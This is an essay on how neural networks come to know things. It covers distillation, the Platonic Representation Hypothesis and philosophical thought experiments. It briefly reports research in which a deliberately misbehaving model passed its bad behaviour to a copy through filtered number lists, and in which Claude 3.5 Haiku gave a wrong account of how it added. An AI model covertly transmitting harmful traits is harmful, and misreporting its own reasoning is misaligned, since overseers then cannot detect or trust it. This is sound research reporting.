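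Experiments on language models mostly support the same conclusion. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models improved at open-ended tasks only when their answers were scored by a reward model, a network trained to imitate human preferences. Rewarding answers that a program could verify eventually stopped helping, whatever the questions were. *SARL* (2026) reports an exception. Its method, which uses no human labels and rewards a model for the structure of its reasoning, raised a score on varied open-ended tasks from 29.9 to 40.3. This large gain may come from better use of what the model had already learned from people, since a reward for well-organised reasoning contains no new information about the world.

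Time is another limit. AlphaZero got the results of 44 million games in nine hours, whereas a single drug trial can take years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such delays could slow AI's improvement.

The case for learning from experience is therefore strongest where results can be checked easily and reliably. In the abstract of *The Era of Experience*, a talk from November 2025, Silver gives three examples: AlphaZero, AlphaProof and DiscoRL, a system that discovered new learning algorithms. A computer could score the results of all three. Silver has since committed his career to the wider claim, leaving Google DeepMind in January 2026 to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*).

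### Reading images that experts could not

Scientific data can also contain information that specialists don't know how to extract. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, published in 2018 by Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google, describes a network trained on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The network could estimate a patient's age to within about 3.3 years on average. It could also tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, which means that if it were shown a randomly chosen man's photograph and a randomly chosen woman's, it would rate the man's as more likely to be a man's about 97% of the time. Eye doctors look at such photographs every day but had not known that the images showed a patient's sex.

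People taught the network in one sense, by supplying the correct answer for every training photograph, but nobody could tell it which parts of the images to use. KMWorld's *Tools, senses, and machine learning* reported that neither computer scientists nor physicians could work out what in the scans had led to its conclusions.

That is no longer entirely true. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues trained another network to predict sex from retinal photographs. It was correct for 85% of healthy eyes from a hospital it hadn't trained on, but for only 69% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. This suggested that the fovea contains some of the relevant information.

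In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues studied images showing which parts of a photograph had influenced their network, and wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ. They tested these guesses on two new sets of photographs and confirmed five. For example, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic nerve. They then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's. The doctors did significantly better afterwards.

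In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The networks' AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99. The obvious explanations didn't account for this, and body mass index alone, for example, gave an AUC of only 0.55. The networks even succeeded on images filtered so heavily that a person couldn't recognise them as X-rays.

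Race as recorded in a hospital is a social category, so the result doesn't show that the networks had found race in the body. William Lotter reported in 2024 that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays influenced the networks' predictions. If patients of different races tend to go to different hospitals or be X-rayed on different machines, a network can predict race partly by recognising the machine. Lotter didn't show that this explains the whole result.

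### A new sense or a better measuring device

KMWorld argues that machine learning extends our senses in a way alien to our minds, whereas ordinary tools magnify powers we already have. But a new sense usually gives access to something previously out of reach, as echolocation does for a bat in the dark. The retinal network used the same photographs as the doctors but read them differently, and the doctors later learned part of its method. It was more like an observer with extraordinary practice than a new sense organ. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex acquire a similar skill, often without being able to say exactly what they look for.

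The comparison with a measuring device is better but also incomplete. The makers of a thermometer know that it responds to temperature, and can work out when its readings will be wrong, for instance in direct sunlight. The makers of the X-ray networks got the right readings without knowing what their devices were responding to. Only later work showed that the networks were responding partly to how the X-rays were taken.

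On Paul's account of instrumental knowledge, people gain knowledge from an instrument only if it suits its task and mostly succeeds at it. A network that recognises X-ray machines could pass every test at one hospital and then fail at another that uses a single machine for every patient. Its users can know something from its readings where they have checked that it works, but elsewhere they are guessing, even if they guess right.

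### Copying what another machine learned

A trained retinal network is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it in minutes. Engineers can also transfer part of what one network learned to another, or combine what two networks learned.

One way to merge networks is to add and subtract their parameters. Suppose that two copies of a network with parameters θ₀ receive extra training, one on medicine and one on law, and end up with parameters θ_M and θ_L. The differences θ_M − θ₀ and θ_L − θ₀ are the changes from each round of training. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding scaled-down versions of both differences to θ₀ can produce one network with both abilities without training it on both subjects. Subtracting a difference can instead weaken the corresponding ability. The results are imperfect because changes made for one task can interfere with those made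 for another.

Editing changes a single association in a model. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a small part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. An engineer could use the same technique to insert a true fact. The model would then give the right answer without having any evidence for it, in its training data or anywhere else. If that counts as knowledge, it is presumably because the engineer knew the fact and inserted it for that reason.

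In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network, including the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers. For example, the teacher might assign a small probability to 3 when given a handwritten 2, which indicates that this particular 2 looks a little like a 3. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

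People do something similar when they learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". But they learn by understanding the description, whereas the student model only adjusted its parameters to match some probabilities.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A language model can even pass on a trait through outputs that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy answered "owl" about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. In another experiment, they trained a model to behave badly, and a copy of the original model trained on its numbers picked up some of the bad behaviour, even after the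 researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect generally depended on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. A simplified calculation shows why. Let both start at θ₀, and let the teacher's extra training move it by a small amount δ. On any input, the outputs of teacher and student then differ by approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, with η a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

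δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it. With a different starting point, J is a different matrix and the argument fails.

These experiments are weak evidence that knowledge of facts can be passed on this way. A fondness for owls isn't true or false, and the researchers didn't show that a student can learn a fact, such as a date in history, from a list of unrelated numbers. The experiment that came closest to testing knowledge used a small network for recognising digits. The student trained only on images of random noise and extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits, yet it identified more than half of the digits in a test where guessing would get 10%. The student did gain know-how, but the network was far simpler than a language model.

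### Angels with ready-made knowledge

Philosophers considered knowledge without learning long before anyone could copy a neural network. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked how angels know things (*Summa Theologiae*, part I, question 55). He thought human minds begin like blank tablets and draw the forms of things from what people perceive. Because he believed angels have no bodies, and so no senses, he concluded that God gives them the forms they need when he creates them.

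Aquinas didn't consider an angel's knowledge inferior, even though an angel's idea of a horse doesn't come from horses. In his view, the idea matches the animal because God made both according to the same pattern.

Unlike an angel's knowledge, a copied network's parameters come from things, through the original's training. If the original learned something false, the copy has the same error. AlphaZero's knowledge of the rules of chess is the closest to an angel's in this respect. Its designers gave it the rules, so it didn't have to learn how knights move by watching them. The same rules govern the games it plays, so the rules it was given can't be wrong for those games. Designers can't give a machine knowledge of medicine this way, because no one wrote the rules of the human body.

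Aquinas held that angels don't learn what they know, because God gave them their ideas when he created them. If such angels are possible, knowing something doesn't require having learned it. The angels still have a history that explains why those ideas are right.

### Swampman and the network made by chance

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined a being without even that kind of history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

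Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he never learned the word in the presence of houses. Davidson doubted that Swampman has any thoughts at all. Ruth Millikan, who ties the content of a thought to what past selection shaped it to do, reached a similar conclusion about accidental duplicates. Interpretationists can disagree, since attributing beliefs to Swampman explains his behaviour as well as it explained Davidson's. Daniel Dennett thought the case too far-fetched to teach us much.

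Davidson's requirement that a system must have learned its own words seems too strict for copied networks. It implies that the original network means something by its words but a copy running the same file on the next computer does not. Companies run the same parameters on thousands of machines at once, some of which took no part in training, and it would be odd to say that only one of them knows where Paris is. Unlike Swampman, who matches Davidson only by chance, every copy matches the original because someone copied it, and the original's answers depend on what people wrote about Paris.

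The true counterpart of Swampman would be a network whose parameters came from a random number generator and happened to equal those of a trained medical model. With a billion parameters of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion, so it will almost certainly never happen. But such a network would answer every medical question as well as the trained model. For reliabilists, whether its answers count as knowledge depends on what they include in the process that produced them. The process that turns questions into answers is as reliable as the trained model's, but a process that also includes generating the parameters is extremely unreliable, because random parameters almost never produce a network that answers medical questions well.

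The second reading fits Gettier's examples better. The travellers who followed a mirage and found water had a true belief, but the water played no part in causing it. Similarly, nothing about lupus explains why the random network describes lupus correctly. This problem doesn't apply to what the network reads after its creation, because its answers then depend on what it read. The same is true of what Swampman learns about his friends once he meets them.

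The random network therefore lacks any reason for its answers to agree with the facts. Testing could provide one without any study. If engineers generated an enormous number of random networks and kept only those that passed a medical exam, the good exam answers of the remaining networks would no longer be a coincidence, because the engineers would have discarded any network that answered badly. On questions unlike any in the exam, these networks would still be right only by luck.

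## How machines represent what they know

The weak claim is that machines know familiar things in unfamiliar ways. Whether this is true depends partly on the form their knowledge takes, which correct answers alone don't reveal. The form also matters in practice, because a network that reaches right answers in an unusual way may make mistakes a person wouldn't. To identify the form, researchers have to look inside the network or ask it a question that only one form of knowledge would help it answer.

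### Adding 36 and 59

Most children learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. Six and nine make 15, so they write down the 5 and carry the 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, which gives 95. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, gets the same answer without writing out any steps.

The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using "features", components that each respond to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 6. They drew a diagram of which features influenced which others. Then they suppressed some features in the model itself and checked whether its output changed as the diagram led them to expect.

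"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without carrying, using two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum of around 92. The other pathway finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which gives 5. Neither result is enough alone, since the estimate is too rough and many numbers end in 5. But if the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the only one ending in 5 is 95.

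When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but it had to learn to add through whatever parameter changes produced the right digits.

People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In an experiment reported by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and almost nobody mentioned the position. The model's method is less familiar than this kind of error, although someone who rounds 59 up to 60 and then takes 1 away also combines an easy estimate with a correction.

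Neural networks can also add in other ways. Small networks of the same general type, trained only on addition, can learn to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by a "Clock" method, which amounts to adding angles. Suppose one turn covers ten numbers, so each number is 36° further round than the last. Then 36 is at 216° (six steps past a full turn) and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn and 180°, or five steps, so the sum ends in 5. The height on the staircase gives the sum's approximate size. This may be a different method from Claude's or a different description of a similar one, since both separate the size of a number from its last digit.

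These studies concern models that answer immediately. A current model that writes out column addition before answering may be using that method, because each new word depends on the words already written. But Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the steps a model writes can be invalid even when its final answer is right, and that training on nonsensical steps can sometimes improve its answers.

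### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. When they asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it answered correctly 79% of the time, but when they named the parent and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts, such as that a fictional person had composed a fictional piece. If the training sentences always named the person first, the models could not name the composer when asked about the piece.

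The training method explains this fairly well. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, trains the model to make her name more likely after his, but not his name more likely after hers. A person who understood the sentence would know how the two are related, and could normally recall either name from the other. But people show the same weakness when they learn by rote. Someone who has memorised French words with their English meanings may hesitate when given the English and asked for the French, and most people are slow to recite the alphabet backwards.

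The failure suggests that the models of 2023 didn't store each such fact as a single state used in both directions, as Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge would require. A model that can name the mother when given the son, but can't do the reverse, seems to need a separate state for each direction and to have only the first.

The reversal curse is now mostly of historical interest. Its most famous example no longer works as a test, because so many discussions of the curse name Pfeiffer and her son in both orders. Even in 2023, models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt. Engineers can also train a model on reordered copies of its text, and a model that reasons at length can find the answer by listing film stars and recalling each one's mother. The cause remains, however, because training a model to predict words in reading order still doesn't link the second name to the first.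 A current model that answers correctly in both directions may hold the fact as a single relation or may have learned each direction separately.

### Testing for a world model

Experiments can test whether an internal state carries information about a thing and whether the system uses that information, which are two of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions for representation. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to be plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. If a probe can read "plural" from the model's activations at that point, they carry the information. Researchers can then erase that information, and if the model starts getting its verbs wrong, it was using it.

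A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose the model wrongly writes "is" after a plural subject. If the probe reads "singular", and changing the state to "plural" makes the model write "are", this is good evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. If the probe still reads "plural", the error came from somewhere else.

The parts of a world model must also relate to one another as the parts of the world do. The standard example is a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could still use probes to read from its activations what occupied each square. When they changed the activations to represent a flipped disc, the network predicted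 moves that were legal on the altered board.

The first probes had to be fairly complicated because the researchers were looking for black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that much simpler probes could detect "mine" and "theirs". The network represents the board from the point of view of whoever moves next, so a disc that keeps its color switches between "mine" and "theirs" each turn. This is a small but clear case of familiar content in an unexpected form. It also shows how a probe can fail when a researcher assumes that the network divides things up as people do.

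The Othello experiment shows that the network used its representation of the board, because the researchers changed the activations as well as reading them. It doesn't show that the network applies one consistent set of rules. Later work described by Millière and Buckner suggests that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right result. They also find no evidence that it uses its board representation to try out possible continuations, as a human player would.

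In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested the consistency of a network trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. It nearly always produced routes that a taxi could drive. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, they found streets that couldn't exist, and the network did badly when they forced it to take detours. Someone who had seen only its ordinary routes would have missed these faults and thought that it knew the city.

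### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues made the same point about physics in 2025, using a network trained on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' positions extremely well. Newton explained such paths by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and to the inverse square of the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little more to predict the forces, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The formula was complicated and physically meaningless, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas.

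This could happen because gravity changes the Earth's motion very little from one day to the next. Consider a rule that predicts the Earth will move tomorrow exactly as far, and in the same direction, as it moved today. Its error is about at², where a is the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun (0.0059 metres per second per second) and t is one day (86,400 seconds). This is about 44,000 kilometres, or 0.03% of the distance to the Sun. The network did much better than this rule, but the example shows that a predictor can be very accurate without encoding anything about gravity.

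The researchers gave their Othello networks a similar test, training them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. They had learned to distinguish positions mainly where the difference affected the next move, which was all their original training required.

This kind of test shows which ideas a network readily applies to a new task. It can't rule out that the network represents masses and distances in some state that the extra training failed to use. It also provides little evidence about language models trained on physics textbooks, since this network was trained only on coordinates. People, too, have made predictions without knowing the underlying law. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from long records of earlier ones, and Kepler described the orbits correctly before anyone had a theory of gravity.

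### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The evidence so far suggests that networks often represent what people know in their own forms. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these forms are becoming more alike. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in Cifuentes, *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, 2026). The name alludes to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are two kinds of shadow, from which networks reconstruct the same world. If that's right, machine knowledge may end up in much the same form whatever its source, and perhaps in a form close to our own.

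No one can test this by comparing two networks' lists of numbers directly. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that training the same network twice on the same data gives different lists for "cat", because each run starts from different random numbers. But the relations between the items can stay the same. In both networks, the list for "cat" might be close to the one for "kitten" and far from the one for "truck".

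Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the photographs' captions to language models, then measured whether photographs that were close together in one model had captions that were close together in the other. More capable language models matched the vision models better. The researchers suggested three reasons for this. The first is that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit only a few. The second is that a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the same representation as other networks. The third is that training tends to favour simple solutions, which leaves less room for differences.

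Ramidi and Scharp survey other evidence for shared structure. In one study, Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model's categories to a language model's words using only the relations within each model, without any pictures paired with their names. With ten categories, they reached 51.1% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. In another, Cichy and colleagues recorded brain activity in people and monkeys looking at the same 92 images, and found that the two species' responses grouped the images in partly similar ways.

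Bender and Koller's octopus might be able to solve its problem this way. An octopus with a camera could arrange its pictures by similarity, arrange the islanders' words in the same way, and look for the best match between the two arrangements. If it found one, it could identify a coconut in a picture without anyone telling it which word goes with which thing.

### Why large networks look more alike than they are

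*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Two features of large networks raise the usual similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

One is width, the number of numbers in each list. Suppose that researchers show n items to two unrelated networks, whose lists have d₁ and d₂ numbers. They take one number from each network and measure how far the two vary together across the items. By chance, this will be slightly above or slightly below zero. Its average is zero, but the average of its square is 1/(n − 1), if the numbers are on a standard scale. Many similarity scores add up these squares over all d₁ × d₂ pairs. Squares are never negative, so the coincidences can't cancel out, and the expected total is

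d₁d₂/(n − 1).

With 1,001 items and lists of 1,000 numbers, the total is 1,000,000/1,000 = 1,000, although the true similarity is zero. A popular score called CKA rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1, but unrelated networks still score higher as their lists get longer relative to the number of items.

Depth, the number of layers, can also raise the similarity score between two networks by chance. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144, just as the top score among people guessing at a quiz is usually higher in a large crowd than in a small one. Capable models tend to be both wide and deep, so both effects raise their scores.

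The remedy is to find out what the same measurement would give by chance. Gröger and colleagues keep the photographs in order, shuffle the captions so that each photograph has the wrong one, and calculate the score again. They apply the same shuffle to every layer and again report the best match, so that choosing the best layers raises the shuffled scores too. After many shuffles they have a threshold τ that chance results rarely exceed, typically only 5% of the time. They set any score s below the threshold to zero, and rescale a higher one to

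(s − τ)/(1 − τ).

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned photographs. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After it, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores did not rise systematically with model size. Other measures that compare the whole arrangement of items also lost their trend.

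Agreement about near neighbours survived. To measure it, researchers find the k items closest to each item in one network and the k closest in the other, and calculate what share the two sets have in common. This has only a small chance level. Take 1,000 items and k = 10. Each item has 999 others that could be its neighbours. If the second network picked ten of these at random, each of the first network's ten would have a 10/999 chance of being among them. The expected overlap is therefore

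k/(n − 1) = 10/999 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. On average the two sets would share only a tenth of an item. The width of the networks doesn't appear in this formula, so wider networks gain nothing by chance. After the correction, the correlation between neighbour agreement and the ability of the language model was still about 0.85.

The networks mostly placed the same items close together, but differed in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. After allowing for chance, they found little evidence for the stronger Platonic hypothesis, but they don't claim to have refuted it, since networks that matched completely would also have the same items near each other.

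### Neighbours, distances and shared attributes

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The measure of neighbours was local and ignored exact distances, while the measures of the whole arrangement depended on distances. To separate the two, the paper used a measure of the whole arrangement that ignored exact distances. This measure joins all the items in each network by the shortest set of links that connects them all, then counts how many links the two networks share. After the same correction for chance, this agreement also tended to rise with the models' capability. So convergence isn't confined to small neighbourhoods, although this test isn't purely global, because the shortest set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour.

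You and colleagues then counted shared links only to the extent that the networks agreed on their length. Each link received the weight

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two networks, and τ here sets how much disagreement they tolerate. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is about 0.91 when τ is 1, but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. The similarity fell as the test became stricter, which any sufficiently strict test would ensure. It is more informative that better models gradually lost their advantage as well. If they were converging on exact distances, some of the advantage should have remained.

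Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that neighbours match better than distances because networks represent a thing roughly as a sum of its attributes. A horse and a zebra share hooves, a mane and four legs, so any good network will place them close together. But one network may give stripes more weight than another, which changes the distance between the two animals. In support, they found that networks often matched better when compared only on these extracted attributes.

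They also found that language models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times as common would have about a tenth of the error. Random error usually shrinks this way with more data, so some of the differences between networks may be mistakes that more data would correct rather than lasting differences in how they represent the world. Bangachev and colleagues doubt Gröger's account of width because real networks are far from random. They think that extra width also lets a network separate its attributes more clearly, which would make wide networks genuinely more alike.

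None of these results shows that networks must converge. Cifuentes studied simple mathematical machines that take in actions, give out observations and keep track of the past in hidden states. He proved that for some patterns of behaviour, machines that behave in the same way can have very different internal structures, even allowing for approximate matches. For two restricted types of machine, however, the smallest versions that behave almost alike must also have almost the same internal structure. The proof applies to a language model only if the model contains a world model of one of these types, and the proof doesn't show whether it does.

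### What the shared structure is about

Even a perfect match between two networks would not settle what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state matches "dog, or horse in poor light" better than it matches "dog". On that reading it makes no mistake, although we would like to say that it represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken. Comparing two networks doesn't help, because both may respond to badly lit horses. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the state is for and how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers need to study what networks do with their representations as well as how similar those representations are.

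Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share structure but deny that it is the fundamental structure of reality. They separate five claims that discussions of the hypothesis often conflate: that a common structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is improving, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend only the first. Networks trained on English and on Portuguese both place dragons near serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. Words like "hot" may also reflect how things affect us more than how they are, since the same bowl of water feels cold to a warmed hand and hot to a cooled one. Yet every network will learn to put "hot" close to "warm".

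Their own explanation is that people made the data. Hikers encounter mountains and trails together, so the two appear together in hikers' sentences and in photographs. Photographs also reflect a human viewpoint, since ordinary cameras record the light that human eyes can detect, usually from about the height of a human head. An alien with other senses might arrange things quite differently.

If Ramidi and Scharp are right, convergence among present networks gives little support to the idea that every intelligence would represent the world as they do, because it might reflect how much the networks inherit from us. A better test would compare networks trained on data that human interests had shaped very differently, or not at all. The experiment on abstract words by Chlapanis and colleagues also showed that agreement among machines doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

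### What a model can put into words

When Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it had added two numbers, it got its own method wrong. In more recent work at Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) find that a model can put only a small part of its internal state into words. This suggests why a model might be unable to report a method it uses.

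The researchers looked for activations that make a model ready to say something, whether or not it goes on to say it. The matrix ∂h_final/∂h describes how a small change to the activations at a middle layer, h, affects the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. The researchers averaged this matrix over a thousand varied texts, and over all later positions in each text, to get a single matrix J for each layer. Applying J to the activations at some moment gives a ranked list of the words that those activations tend to make more likely, then or later. Because averaging reduces the influence of any particular text, the list reflects what the model is generally disposed to say in that state.

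The lists contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, its list included "halfway" and then "done". Other lists identified a bug in code the model was reading and the function of a protein it had received only as a sequence of letters.

Gurnee and colleagues call the reportable part of the model's activity the J-space. Most of what the model represents lies outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many simple conclusions automatically, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the processing outside the J-space to the way a reader's brain adjusts her posture without her noticing.

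The researchers also tried to change how a model behaves by changing what it would say. They trained it to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, though they had never trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations from the J-space undid most of the improvement. This is better evidence than the word lists alone, because it suggests that the model acts on the same representations it would use to describe its reasons.

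The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and they acknowledge large differences between models and brains. For example, activity in a brain circulates back through the workspace, whereas activity in the model passes through the layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, examined the work before publication. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the research was still changing during their exchanges with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions.

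The model's rough estimate of 36 plus 59 may have lain outside its J-space, which could explain why it fell back on the textbook explanation. Nobody had checked, because the two studies used different models and the addition study came first. The method looks for directions that correspond to single tokens, so in its basic form it misses ideas that take several words to express, although the researchers describe extensions that can find some of them. If a model had an idea for which no language has a word, it wouldn't appear on the list, even if the model could explain it in a paragraph.

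## Whether machines can have concepts that people cannot grasp

People can understand a concept that has no name. They scrolled compulsively through bad news before anyone called this "doomscrolling", and they knew what they were doing. So a machine could have a concept that no language has a word for, and people might still grasp it after a few sentences of explanation. The stronger claim, that machines know things people could not know, requires concepts that such an explanation could not convey.

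Some concepts are hard to put into words but possible to learn from examples. Musicians, for instance, learn to swing a rhythm mostly by listening to other musicians. Other concepts may be too large to hold in mind. Programmers have computed the correct result of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and in some, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Anyone can look up the right move at each point, but even grandmasters struggle to find a plan in the sequence. Finally, a concept might be impossible in principle for humans to grasp, even with unlimited teaching, time and notes.

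Unnamed concepts and concepts that people can learn from examples don't support the more demanding reading of the strong claim, because people can acquire them with the machine's help. Concepts that are too large are a borderline case. Every chess player understands what "White can force a win" means, but nobody can tell in every position whether it is true. Only closed concepts clearly support the more demanding reading, and philosophers disagree about whether the idea of such a concept makes sense.

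### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

Donald Davidson, who later invented Swampman, argued in 1974 that it doesn't. His target in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" was the view that different cultures, or scientists of different periods, can have systems of concepts so different that neither side could express the other's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has a system of concepts has a language that expresses it.
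2. So two systems of concepts differ only where nobody could translate one language into the other.
3. To count some sounds or marks as a language, we must be able to make sense of its sentences being true.
4. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by way of a translation into our own language.
5. So we can't make sense of a language, or a system of concepts, that nobody could translate into ours.

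The fourth step relies on Alfred Tarski's work on truth. "Schnee ist weiss" is true exactly when snow is white. A theory of truth for German has to produce a statement like this for every German sentence, and the second half of each statement translates the German sentence quoted in the first.

Davidson also considered languages that we can translate only in part. To begin translating anyone, we have to assume that most of what they believe is true. Suppose they then apply the word we translate as "fish" to whales. They may have a broader concept than ours, or our concept and a false belief about whales. Davidson thought nothing could settle this in general, so a partial breakdown in translation isn't a clear case of different concepts either.

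AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by self-play, would have no concepts under Davidson's first premise, because it has no language. Many people who study animals would reject that premise, since pigeons can learn to sort photographs that show trees from photographs that don't. AlphaZero's wins are also a kind of evidence that Davidson's argument leaves out. If a program keeps winning with moves that nobody can explain, it is evidently responding to something real about chess, whereas sounds that nobody can translate might be noise.

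### Minds that stay nine years old

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining a world in which everyone stays at the mental level of a nine-year-old for life. These people can talk, count and tell stories, but none of them could ever understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. If one of them suggested that there may be truths nobody like them could grasp, she would be right. But someone else in that world could use Davidson's argument to conclude that her suggestion makes no sense. That conclusion would be false, so we shouldn't trust the argument when we use it ourselves. For all we know, other beings can understand truths that we could never grasp.

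A defender of Davidson can point out that we know what the nine-year-olds are missing only because we can say it in our own language, and that nobody can say whatever we are missing. That is true, but it shows only that we can't give an example. Nagel's conclusion that truths we can't grasp could exist doesn't require an example.

David Deutsch defends a more optimistic view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people can in principle understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and memory, partly because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation. If he's right, no concept is beyond us in principle, though many may require more time or memory than we have. But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. If a network performs a billion multiplications to evaluate one chess position, a person doing one every ten seconds, without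 sleeping, would take about 317 years to repeat them and might still have no idea why the position was good.

Colin McGinn stated the opposite view precisely in 1989. He defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property. The property can still be real, and other minds may grasp it easily. Noam Chomsky's example is a rat, which can learn to run many mazes but not one where the correct turns follow the prime numbers.

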